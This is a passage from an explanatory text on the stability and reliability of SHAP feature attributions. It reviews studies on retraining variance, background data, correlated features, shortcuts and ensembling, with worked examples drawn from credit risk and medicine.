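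They tested five types of model: a single decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, an MLP and FT-Transformer, which is a Transformer for tabular data. The table gives the source that generally caused more variation on each dataset. The last column gives the share of paired runs in which the three highest-ranked features differed. It covers only repeated KernelSHAP runs on an unchanged FT-Transformer, which was the least stable of the five models by this measure.

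| Dataset | Cases | Features | Larger source of variation | Top three differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Training | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Training | 28% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | SHAP calculation | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | SHAP calculation | 24% |

Retraining mattered more on the two small datasets, although not for every type of model. Networks trained on a few hundred cases can differ more from each other, which probably explains much of this. The background size also contributes because it is fixed at 100 cases. Diabetes has 313 training cases, so two random backgrounds share about 32 cases, whereas two from ACS Income usually share none. This overlap makes repeated SHAP runs look more alike on small datasets. Hwang and colleagues do not claim that dataset size causes the pattern.

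The SHAP seed did not control all the randomness, because the software did not let the researchers completely fix which feature subsets KernelSHAP chose. But on the three datasets with ten or fewer features, KernelSHAP had enough evaluations to cover every subset, so the variation should come almost entirely from the background. German Credit has 65,536 subsets, of which KernelSHAP used at most 1,024.

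Attributions often varied more for neural networks than for tree models, but the difference depended on the dataset. Two further experiments compared the networks directly, again without retraining them between runs. The figures are for marginal SHAP with randomly chosen background data.

| Dataset | Model | Leading feature differed | Top three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8 features) | MLP | 9.0% | 19.9% |
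| Diabetes (8 features) | FT-Transformer | 7.1% | 26.2% |
| Arrhythmia (278 features) | MLP | 37.9% | about 80% |
| Arrhythmia (278 features) | FT-Transformer | 36.0% | about 80% |

Neither network was clearly more stable. The MLP's leading feature changed slightly more often, while FT-Transformer's top three changed more often on Diabetes. Stability differed much more between the datasets, partly because SHAP kept only ten features per explanation on Arrhythmia. Two runs typically had about five of their ten features in common.

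Conditional removal was somewhat more repeatable than marginal removal on Diabetes. The leading feature differed in 5.8% of paired runs for the MLP and 5.2% for FT-Transformer. The two calculations used different sampling settings, so this does not show that conditional removal is more stable in general.

Choosing background samples more carefully did not stop the leading features from changing between runs. "Compress then explain" (CTE) chooses 100 cases that together resemble the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of paired runs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0% for FT-Transformer. But across all five models, the share with a different top three ranged from 10% to 65% under random sampling, CTE and a third method that balances the background across predicted risks. The share never exceeded 49% under random sampling, so it was higher for at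 least one model under a more elaborate method.

Using 100 K-means cluster centres as the background, a common shortcut, made repeated runs agree closely but moved the attributions away from those obtained with the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random sampling and 16% for CTE. Repeating the calculation would not have revealed this, because the K-means runs agreed with each other more closely than those of the other two methods.

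### How a stable distance can hide a changing ranking

Hwang and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between attributions, and by this measure SHAP looked stable. The share of paired runs whose distance exceeded their threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. When several features are nearly tied, their rankings can change even if the attributions barely change, as in this example.

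| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| D | 0.038 | 0.040 |

The Euclidean distance between the two sets of attributions is less than 0.003, but the top three features change from A, B and C to A, B and D. An applicant who receives three reasons for a rejection would get a different third reason, even though the attributions themselves are almost the same.

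Changes of this kind explain only part of the instability. On German Credit and Diabetes, FT-Transformer's usual top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of runs, so most of the changes were among lower-ranked features. On Give Me Some Credit, it stayed first in only 70.2% of runs with random backgrounds, so even an explanation that gave only one reason would often change.

Some variation is inevitable, so any such measure needs a baseline. For rankings, the researchers simulated random departures from a shared order, making a ranking less likely with each additional swap of neighbouring features. The baseline was the average distance between two simulated rankings. They compared top-three lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of shared features to all features that appear in either list.

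The threshold for German Credit was 0.298. Replacing one of the top three features gives a distance of $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$, so any change to which features are in the top three exceeds the threshold. The same is true of the other datasets, since the number of features hardly affects the threshold. The reported percentages are therefore the share of paired runs with a different top three.

The baseline for Euclidean distance has a more serious limitation. It randomly divides a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, regardless of the prediction being explained. For a dataset with ten features, the formula gives a lowest threshold of about 0.125. But if the absolute attributions in each of two explanations total only 0.06, the explanations can be at most 0.12 apart, which is below the threshold, even if they share no features. Many predictions on Give Me Some Credit may have attributions this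 small, because only 6.7% of its borrowers fell seriously behind on payments. The 0% result is therefore little evidence of whether these attributions are stable relative to their size.

A measure that compares whole rankings, with more weight on the top, gave a result between these extremes. On Give Me Some Credit, 23–42% of paired runs exceeded the measure's baseline for the decision tree, the MLP and FT-Transformer. Hwang and colleagues chose their baseline settings partly to match the variation they saw. They treat the baselines as reference points, not as tests of statistical significance.

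### Which features move

In a study of credit card default, the top feature's rank barely changed between models, while mid-ranked features moved a long way. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with different seeds on 30,000 Taiwanese accounts. The AUC ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781. The credit limit had the highest global importance in 96 models and the second highest in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September 2005 ranked second in 93 models.

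In contrast, the use of revolving credit in August had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. The data preparation may have contributed. Lin and Wang turned each month's repayment status into a set of yes-or-no features, so the models could probably use the revolving credit feature for July or September almost as well as the one for August.

The bottom of the ranking was also stable, because a feature that almost never applies has almost no global importance in any model. The feature that always came last marked an eight-month payment delay in April, which applied to only two of the 30,000 accounts. Features this rare also raise overall measures of agreement such as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.9775 across the 100 models, even though one feature moved by 46 places.

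The cause of the variation is less clear. With its default settings, XGBoost uses every case and every feature to build each tree, so changing the seed alone should produce the same model. The seed must therefore have affected something else, such as random subsampling or the division into training and test data. Lin and Wang do not say which, so their result applies to repeated training in general and not to the seed in particular.

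Middle ranks also appear to be less stable when only the background data change. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network to predict death in intensive care from 21 measurements. They applied DeepSHAP with 100 random backgrounds of each size. The table shows how similar each quarter of the global ranking was between two backgrounds, where 1 means the same set of features.

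| Quarter of the ranking | 100 background cases | 1,000 background cases |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| Second | 0.787 | 0.855 |
| Third | 0.832 | 0.911 |
| Bottom | 0.950 | 0.993 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important features more reliably than those in between. Much of the pattern in this table comes from how they divided the ranking into quarters, because a feature can leave a middle quarter in either direction but can leave the top or bottom quarter in only one.

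With 100 background cases, similarity is 0.097 below perfect for the top quarter of the ranking and 0.050 below for the bottom quarter. Subtracting each shortfall from that of the neighbouring quarter leaves 0.116 for the second quarter and 0.118 for the third. These remainders roughly estimate how much features move across the midpoint of the ranking, which is only slightly more than they move out of the top quarter. A stricter measure, which also counts the order of features within each quarter, gave a similar pattern.

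The size of the background had a clearer effect. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 cases reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 14 for age and 5 for heart rate. The expected factor is about 10, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases. The stability of the rankings improved more slowly. Hwang and colleagues, who tried backgrounds of up to 1,600 cases, also found that some increases did not make the top three features more stable.

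Weak features can also change sign between equally good models. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, work out when this can happen in a linear model. Suppose that the features are independent and have an average of zero, so that a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. If all models with an average squared error within $\varepsilon$ of the best are acceptable, a coefficient can move by up to

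$$\sqrt{\varepsilon / \sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the feature. The sign can therefore change whenever the feature's typical (root-mean-square) attribution in the best model is smaller than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Correlation makes such changes easier. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, each coefficient can move 2.3 times as far, because a change in one can largely make up for a change in the other.

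### Confident, uncertain and wrong predictions

A prediction's confidence is only a partial guide to whether its attributions can be trusted. Hwang and colleagues repeated the SHAP calculation for confident predictions (a probability of at most 10% or at least 90%) and uncertain ones (40–60%). Attributions generally varied more for the uncertain predictions. This agrees with earlier work they cite that connects uncertain predictions with unreliable explanations, including *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* by Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021). On Give Me Some Credit, however, several types of model had less stable rankings for the confident predictions.

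A likely reason is that when the outcome is rare, a confident prediction can still be close to the base value. If the base value is near the default rate of 6.7%, a predicted risk of 4% counts as confident, but its SHAP attributions add up to a net difference of less than 3 percentage points. The attributions may then all be small and close together, so minor changes in the background reorder them. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that small gaps between attributions are responsible, but they have not shown that the rarity of the outcome causes those gaps.

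FT-Transformer gave the rejected German Credit applicant from the beginning of this reference a 94% probability of bad credit risk, yet no two of the five SHAP runs had the same top three features. Credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th. The attribution of existing credit lines ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, so the runs did much more than reorder features with nearly equal attributions. This applicant is an extreme example. For the median applicant, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

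Retrained models can agree on a prediction but explain it differently, so comparing their predictions is not enough to judge how uncertain an explanation is. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 MLPs on simulated data, changing only the random seed, and kept the best 3%, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks gave almost the same probability but had gradients pointing in very different directions. On three real risk-assessment datasets, they also found that agreement between predictions did not reliably indicate agreement between Shapley-based explanations.

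Comparing predictions before and after retraining can sometimes show that attributions changed, but it can't show that they stayed the same. If two models have the same base value but different predictions, at least one attribution must also differ, as it must when similar patients receive different risks. If the predictions are equal too, the attributions must have the same sum, but the models can divide it among the features in completely different ways.

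None of these experiments directly compares the stability of attributions for right and wrong predictions, but the results of Black and colleagues allow an indirect comparison. Their selective ensemble takes a vote among its networks and gives no answer when the majority is too small to rule out chance. With 20 networks trained from different seeds, it gave no answer for 16.5% of German Credit test cases. Gradients were markedly more consistent when these cases were excluded, so explanations were less stable where the networks disagreed.

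Those cases were also harder to predict. An ordinary majority vote was right in 74.7% of all cases, while the selective ensemble answered correctly in 66.4%. The 8.3-percentage-point difference must come from the cases the ensemble left unanswered, so a majority vote was right in only about half of those, compared with about 80% of the others. Wrong predictions were therefore about three times as likely as right ones to be among the cases with less stable explanations. Even so, the networks largely agreed on about two-thirds of the cases the majority vote got wrong.

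## Does high accuracy make attributions trustworthy?

High accuracy is good evidence that a model's predictions will be right on cases like those in its test set. It is weaker evidence that the model's attributions are trustworthy, because many models can make the same predictions while using the features differently. An accurate model may also rely on a pattern that doesn't hold outside its own data. Some critics argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly even for a classifier that never makes a mistake.

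### Equally accurate models

Suppose a lender receives reports of missed payments from two credit bureaus, A and B, and the reports always agree. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, and their true default risk is 80%, compared with 20% for everyone else. A model can take this information from either bureau or from both. The table shows four possible models and their SHAP values, computed with marginal removal, for an applicant who has missed a payment.

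| Model | Attribution of A | Attribution of B | Reliance on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.6A$ | 0.30 | 0 | 2.13 |
| $0.2 + 0.3A + 0.3B$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.28 |
| $0.2 + 0.6B$ | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| $0.2 + 0.8A - 0.2B$ | 0.40 | −0.10 | 3.00 |

All four models give every real applicant the correct probability, so no test score can distinguish them. The last one treats a missed payment reported by B as a sign of lower risk. Conditional removal gives each bureau 0.15 in all four models, because it uses only applicants whose reports agree. With marginal removal, the earlier bound on attribution differences does not guarantee similar attributions, because the models disagree about impossible applicants whose reports conflict.

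The last column shows "model reliance", a measure from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018). It is the model's average loss with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary average loss. The loss here is squared error. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the loss.

Fisher and colleagues study the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's, which they call the Rashomon set. The lowest and highest reliance on a feature within this set show how far a conclusion about that feature depends on the choice of model. For bureau A, reliance ranges from 1 to 3 among linear models whose outputs stay between 0 and 1, with no loss of accuracy. Dong and Rudin later plotted such importance values across near-optimal models as a "cloud".

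In simulations, Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to data with increasing curvature and tried to estimate how much the true relationship relied on each feature. Intervals based on the whole set of good models were two to four times as wide as ordinary bootstrap intervals for a single model, but they remained reliable under moderate curvature, where the bootstrap intervals began to fail. With more curvature, both kinds failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate.

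Researchers can also use the range to learn about a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida and calculated how much a model could rely on race and sex while still predicting the scores well. They concluded that race, sex and their possible stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relied on those features as much as COMPAS did.

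### Twenty-one models of one process

Electrospinning uses high voltage to draw a polymer solution into very thin fibres. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict fibre diameter from four settings. Tree ensembles did best, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) close to 0.9. Linear models did moderately well, and neural networks did worse and were less consistent.

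Every model ranked solution concentration first by global importance. The other three settings had almost equal average ranks, at 2.9 for flow rate, 3.0 for voltage and 3.1 for distance to the collector. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.584, close to the 0.60 expected if every model had put concentration first and ordered the rest at random. As a group, the models therefore agreed on the most important setting but agreed on the order of the others no more than chance would predict, although tree models agreed more with one another.

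Mahdian and colleagues conclude that predicting well and explaining reliably are separate properties. Their figures support this only in part, because the figures pool all 21 models, including the inaccurate ones. The researchers also used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the rest, and the study of chemical compounds showed how much changing the SHAP algorithm can alter the attributions. Comparing only models with similar $R^2$, using a single SHAP algorithm, would test the claim directly.

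### First-mover bias

Correlated features may cause a particular problem in gradient-boosting methods such as XGBoost, where each new tree predicts the residuals (the errors left by the earlier trees). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, propose the following mechanism:

1. Features A and B carry almost the same information, and a tiny numerical difference leads the first tree to split on A.
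2. That tree removes part of the shared signal from the residuals, so both features become less useful to the next tree.
3. A keeps a slight advantage, because the remaining residuals favour the feature that the model has already partly fitted.
4. Over thousands of trees the advantage accumulates, and A ends up with most of the importance. Another training run might have favoured B.

The third step is the least secure, because an early choice need not reinforce itself. Suppose A and B each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is their average. Both have a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome. After a first step that subtracts $0.1A$, the covariance with the residuals is 0.85 for A and 0.86 for B, so a linear learner would choose B next. Trees do not fit straight lines, so this example does not refute the mechanism.

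There is better evidence that importance becomes concentrated, whatever the reason. Caraker and colleagues simulated groups of five equally important features. As they added trees to a single model, the share of a group's importance attributed to its top feature grew steadily. The share stayed flat when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the attributions. This second result is less informative, because averaging would cancel arbitrary choices whatever their cause.

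Their proposed remedy, DASH, relies on this cancellation. It trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings and gives each tree only 10–50% of the features. It keeps the models that predict nearly as well as the best one, selects up to 30 that use the features differently, and averages their SHAP values. A simpler alternative is to retrain one model with different seeds and average the results. The table shows the average rank correlation between the global rankings from repeated runs.

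| Data | Best of 30 tuned models | One very large model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no correlation | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Simulated, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California housing | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Caraker and colleagues regard the large model, which has about 15,000 trees in sequence, as strong evidence for their mechanism, but it also predicted worse in the simulations. At a correlation of 0.9, its typical error was 0.733, compared with 0.613 for the best tuned model and a lowest possible error of 0.5. It was also the least stable model when the features were uncorrelated and none had a close rival. The superconductor data are stronger evidence because the large model's error there was less than 2% higher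 than the best tuned model's, yet its rankings were much less stable.

The breast cancer data have 30 features, and 21 pairs have correlations above 0.9. The researchers kept the data fixed and changed only the training, so the low stability of 0.376 reflects arbitrary differences between models. Searching harder for an accurate model did not improve stability, which was 0.339 for the best of 200 models. Stability does not prove accuracy either. In the simulations with a correlation of 0.9, a random forest was as stable as DASH, but its typical error was 0.957, compared with 0.591 for DASH.

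Averaging over seeds worked as well as DASH in the linear simulations, which suggests that independent training matters more than the details of the method. DASH did better when the true relationship was nonlinear and the correlation was high. Both methods also came closer to the "true" ranking than single models did when features were correlated. However, Caraker and colleagues had defined equal shares within a correlated group as correct, and they acknowledge that this favours DASH. Equal shares would be misleading if A drives the outcome and B is only correlated with A.

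Because SHAP is linear, the averaged attributions describe the average of the models. They may not describe the one model a bank uses to make decisions, and Caraker and colleagues recommend DASH as an audit of that model. In a companion paper with a computer-checked proof, they show that when features are collinear, no ranking from a single model can have all three of these properties: faithfulness to the model, stability across equivalent models, and a definite order for every pair of features. In the credit bureau example, a faithful ranking puts A first for the model $0.2 + 0.6A$ and B first for $0.2 + 0.6B$, so a single ranking that contradicts neither model has to leave the two features tied.

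### Correlation in other models

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested four kinds of model on simulated data with 50,000 cases and 50 features. The outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They compared the true order of the weights with the rankings from SHAP and three other methods, and repeated the test 500 times.

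With independent features, every method recovered almost the correct order. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. The correlations between features were mostly weak, with a median size of about 0.20.

Cickovic and Serafino blame the methods' assumption that features are independent. But their test measures how well the attributions match the data, so the models could also be at fault. Correlation alone cannot change a linear model's feature ranking under marginal removal if the model has learned the right coefficients and the features have the same spread. The post doesn't report the models' accuracy, which would help show whether they had learned the wrong weights.

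### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in a model's own data but not elsewhere. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals, because they relied on details unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images. Attribution maps helped to reveal this by correctly showing which details the models used.

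A small example shows why a test score may not reveal the problem. Suppose half the patients in the training hospitals have a disease. A text marker on the X-ray matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, because most of the positive images came from a hospital that uses it. A cloudy patch in the lung matches 80% of the time. If the two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, the best possible predictor adds $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ to the log-odds of disease when the marker is present and $\ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ when the patch is present, and subtracts the same amounts when each is absent.

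For an image with both features, these numbers are also the marginal SHAP values. The model's decisions always follow the marker, so it is 95% accurate on new patients from the same hospitals. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to the diagnosis, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, while a model that used only the patch would still be 80% accurate.

More data from the original hospitals would not correct the model, because it is already the best possible predictor there. The problem is easier to detect from its attributions than from its accuracy, since a reader who knows that a text marker is not a symptom can see that something is wrong. It is harder to notice when the shortcut looks medically plausible. For example, if most of the healthy patients were children, a model could rely on signs of age in the image without arousing suspicion.

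### Large attributions for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to the Shapley values themselves. Their main example is a classifier with four features, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. They explain its output of 0 for the case where all four features are 0.

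They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, meaning that dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. Here the only such set contains the second, third and fourth features. When those are all 0, the output is 0 whatever the first feature is, so the first feature is irrelevant. Yet if all combinations of feature values are equally common, the first feature has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

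The attribution arises because only cases whose first feature is 0 can have an output of 1, so learning that it is 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. This effect disappears once the other three features are known, but SHAP averages over every combination of the other features that could already be known. The calculation is exact, and the classifier is always right if the real outcome follows the same rule, so neither approximation nor inaccuracy explains the attribution.

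The first feature's attribution is positive, so it counts against the output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the attribution is misleading even if nobody mistakes it for a reason for that output, because changing the first feature would not change the prediction. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 11.65% of them, at least one case had an irrelevant feature with a larger attribution than a relevant feature of the same sign.

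Percentages of functions overstate how often the problem affects individual predictions, because a function counts if any of its 16 possible cases is affected. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.7% of functions but in only 10% of cases. An irrelevant feature had the largest attribution in 1.9% of functions and 0.16% of cases. These percentages also cover all possible functions, and trained models may be quite different.

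Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give a counterexample with numerical outputs in *The Explanation Game*. Rescaled to default risks, their model outputs 0.70 for anyone who has missed a payment. For everyone else, it outputs 0.90 if savings are low and 0.10 if they are good. For an applicant with a missed payment and low savings, the missed payment alone determines the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and that of low savings is 0.10. The zero averages two opposite effects. Learning of the missed payment raises the expected risk from 0.60 to 0.70 when nothing else is known, and lowers it from 0.80 to 0.70 when the low savings are already known.

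They keep the Shapley formula but redefine $v(S)$ as 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee a prediction similar to the actual one, and 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always score 0. In the four-feature example, the three relevant features score one third each, and in the lending example the missed payment scores 1.

The new scores always add up to 1 unless the model's output is constant, so they don't show how far a feature moved the risk or in which direction. They also depend on how close predictions must be to count as similar. If a difference of 20 percentage points counts as similar, low savings also guarantee a similar prediction, and each feature in the lending example scores one half.

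Marques-Silva and colleagues compared SHAP scores with new scores based on whether features guarantee a prediction. Across ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, they found essentially no correlation between the two scores' rankings. They present this as further evidence against SHAP, but two measures with different definitions can disagree without either being wrong. The new scores were also approximate, because the researchers checked whether features guaranteed a prediction only against a sample of cases, which may have missed counterexamples.

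The dispute is therefore largely about what "relevant" means. An applicant may want to know whether the decision would be the same whatever their savings were. Answering that requires a guarantee, which SHAP values do not provide. A SHAP value instead suits a risk analyst who wants to know how savings shift the expected risk, averaged over which other features might already be known. The counterexamples show that one answer cannot be substituted for the other, and that a SHAP value of zero does not prove that a feature has no influence.

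### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

Günther and colleagues' earlier finding that SHAP values are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth also depends on how they define "informative". They count an explanation as informative only if the candidate models it leaves are less able to fit random labels than the full set. For a model with ten features, the SHAP values give ten equations, too few to determine the 1,023 unknown averages in the calculation.

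Marginal SHAP values for one applicant depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that applicant. If the features are continuous, almost nobody else has exactly the same income or debt. A deep enough tree can therefore classify other applicants in almost any way without changing this applicant's attributions.

The result holds even for models that add up a separate curve for each feature, where SHAP recovers every feature's contribution exactly. If the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, the contribution of an income of $40,000 gives no information about the contribution of $40,001. SHAP's attributions are correct for each applicant, but they can't be generalised to another applicant without a guarantee that the model is simple or stable.

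High accuracy constrains a model's outputs only for inputs that occur. Günther and colleagues give an example with two features that are always equal, like the reports from the two credit bureaus. Marginal attributions also depend on the model's outputs for impossible inputs, where the two features differ, so they are uninformative in this example even when the model is fairly simple.

They conclude that, without further guarantees, such explanations provide no tangible information, and they doubt that the explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. The first claim is too strong if "information" has its ordinary meaning. With marginal removal, a feature that the model ignores always has an attribution of exactly zero, so a correctly calculated nonzero value for an applicant's sex proves that the model uses it, which would matter to an auditor looking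 for discrimination. This discovery doesn't count as information under the formal definition, because the deep trees that remain after ruling out every model that ignores sex can fit random labels almost as well as the full set can.

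## How should SHAP be used when a model is weak or unstable?

A developer can use SHAP to find out which features a model relies on, even if the model predicts poorly. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained XGBoost to predict random numbers from 20 random features. The best possible prediction was a constant, but XGBoost fitted chance patterns in the small training set. SHAP showed which features the model used. Permutation importance on test data identified none of the 20 as relevant, because none of them helped to predict new cases.

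A developer who sees both results knows that the model is responding to noise. SHAP can similarly expose shortcuts, such as reliance on text markers in X-rays. For debugging, the attributions have to describe the model in use, not an average of several models. Marginal removal suits this purpose because it assigns zero attribution to features the model ignores.

A weak model's SHAP plot is poor evidence about the outcome itself. Molnar and colleagues warn that "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model" when the aim is to learn about the process behind the data. They simulated an outcome equal to $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise and plotted how three models' average predictions changed with each feature. A linear regression produced straight lines because it could not represent the true relationship. A random forest overfitted the training data and produced jagged curves.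 A support vector machine had low error on both training and test data, and its curves came closest to the truth. Marginal SHAP uses these curves as its $v(S)$ terms when only one feature is known, so the same faults would enter the attributions.

Good predictions do not justify causal conclusions. In one simulation, a linear model with five features explained 94% of the variance. All five coefficients had absolute values of about 0.33, but only two of the features caused the outcome. A consequence of the outcome can be as useful for prediction as a cause, as when a model predicts an infection from a fever.

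### Attributing the loss instead of the output

SHAP divides up a model's output, so a feature that makes predictions worse can have a large attribution. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, avoid this with SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's loss. They define the value of a set of features as the reduction in loss from knowing them:

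$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the true outcome, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average output, and $f_S$ is its average output given the features in $S$.

Suppose applicants who have missed a payment default 80% of the time and others 20%. A model has learned this, but it also adds 0.10 to the predicted risk if the applicant's account number is odd and subtracts 0.10 if it is even. Half of applicants have missed a payment, half have odd account numbers, and the two features are independent.

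| Features known | Predicted risk | Mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Missed payment | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Account number | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Both | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

SHAP gives a global importance of 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.10 for the account number. The SAGE values are 0.09 and −0.01, so the account number moves predictions but makes them slightly worse. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% with or without the account number.

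Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values are never negative for the best possible predictor if the loss is squared error or log loss. A clearly negative value on enough test data is therefore a sign that the model can be improved. They also report that SAGE can help find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly. If a data error scrambles a feature after training, the model still uses that feature, but doing so now increases the loss.

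SAGE cannot detect information that the model did not learn. Under marginal removal, a useful feature that the model does not use gets a value of zero, just as a useless feature does. SAGE can also fail when data are scarce, as it did in the earlier XGBoost simulation by Wallsberger and colleagues.

SAGE also needs true outcomes, so it cannot explain a new applicant's prediction. Loss attributions for a single past applicant are also hard to interpret. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment and an odd account number repays the loan. The missed payment has a loss attribution of −0.42 and the account number −0.14. The informative feature looks worse than the useless one only because this applicant was among the 20% who repay despite a missed payment. Averaging over many applicants removes this effect of chance.

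### Averaging over an ensemble

If attributions change each time a model is retrained, an analyst can train several models and average their attributions. Because SHAP is linear, this is the same as explaining the average model. If $\bar f$ is the average of $K$ models $f_1, \dots, f_K$, then

$$\phi_i(\bar f, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(f_k, x).$$

The analyst has to average the attributions before taking absolute values. If a feature has an attribution of +0.05 in half the models and −0.05 in the other half, its attribution in the average model is zero, but averaging the models' global importances would give 0.05.

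Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, tested ensembles on 240 datasets with known relevant features. Each dataset had 100 features, which were independent, in tightly correlated groups, or taken from the gene activity of leukaemia patients. The simulated outcomes ranged from a weighted sum of features to combinations of features that mattered only together. Janizek counted how many relevant features had appeared by each position in a model's feature ranking, then rescaled the area under the resulting curve so that random rankings score 0 and perfect ones score 1.

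Ensembles of 20 models, each trained on a different bootstrap sample, found relevant features better on average than single models, and their scores varied less. The advantage remained when Janizek compared ensembles and single models with similar prediction error, so better prediction does not fully explain it. On the gene data, ensembling also helped XGBoost more than the standard methods of penalizing model complexity or limiting the features available to each tree.

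In a test with correlated features, attributions from two single XGBoost models had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from two ensembles had 0.98. Averaging alone could produce nearly all of this increase. If each model's attributions were a common pattern plus independent noise, averaging 20 models would raise the similarity from 0.77 to about 0.985. The common pattern could be wrong, so the increase shows that ensemble attributions are more stable, but not that they are more accurate. The scores against known features are better evidence that ensembles help.

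These rankings came from SAGE, and the averaging formula does not hold for SAGE because the loss is not linear in the model. Suppose one model adds 0.10 to the risk for odd account numbers and subtracts 0.10 for even ones, while another does the opposite. The account number has a SAGE value of −0.01 in each model but zero in their average, because the two effects cancel. Analysts who want SAGE values for an ensemble therefore have to compute them on the ensemble itself.

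Ensembling reduces only the errors that differ between models. Write each model as $f_k = f^* + b + u_k$, where $f^*$ is the best possible predictor, $b$ is the error that all the models share and $u_k$ is the error specific to one model. Then

$$\phi_i(\bar f, x) = \phi_i(f^*, x) + \phi_i(b, x) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i(u_k, x).$$

If the last term has a standard deviation of 0.06 for one model, averaging 20 models with independent errors reduces it to about 0.013. Averaging does not change the term $\phi_i(b, x)$, which includes the effects of shortcuts, wrong labels and relationships that this type of model cannot represent. It also includes chance patterns in the dataset, because each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases and so repeats many of those patterns. A large ensemble can therefore give attributions that are very stable but wrong.

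Janizek first compared methods that did not use ensembles, and all of them tended to do poorly when the features were as correlated as real gene measurements. For real leukaemia data, Janizek averaged the attributions of 100 XGBoost models that predicted how well pairs of drugs work together. The average was stable, but there was no known list of relevant genes to check it against.

### Summarising repeated training runs

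An average does not show how much the individual runs differed. *RoSHAP* ranks features by a score that includes this variation. In each run, the analyst draws a bootstrap sample, trains a model on it and calculates SHAP values for the cases left out. The analyst then adds up the absolute attributions of each feature. Over all runs, the score is

$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s},$$

where $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the feature's total is zero, $m$ is the median of its nonzero totals and $s$ is the standard deviation of its totals.

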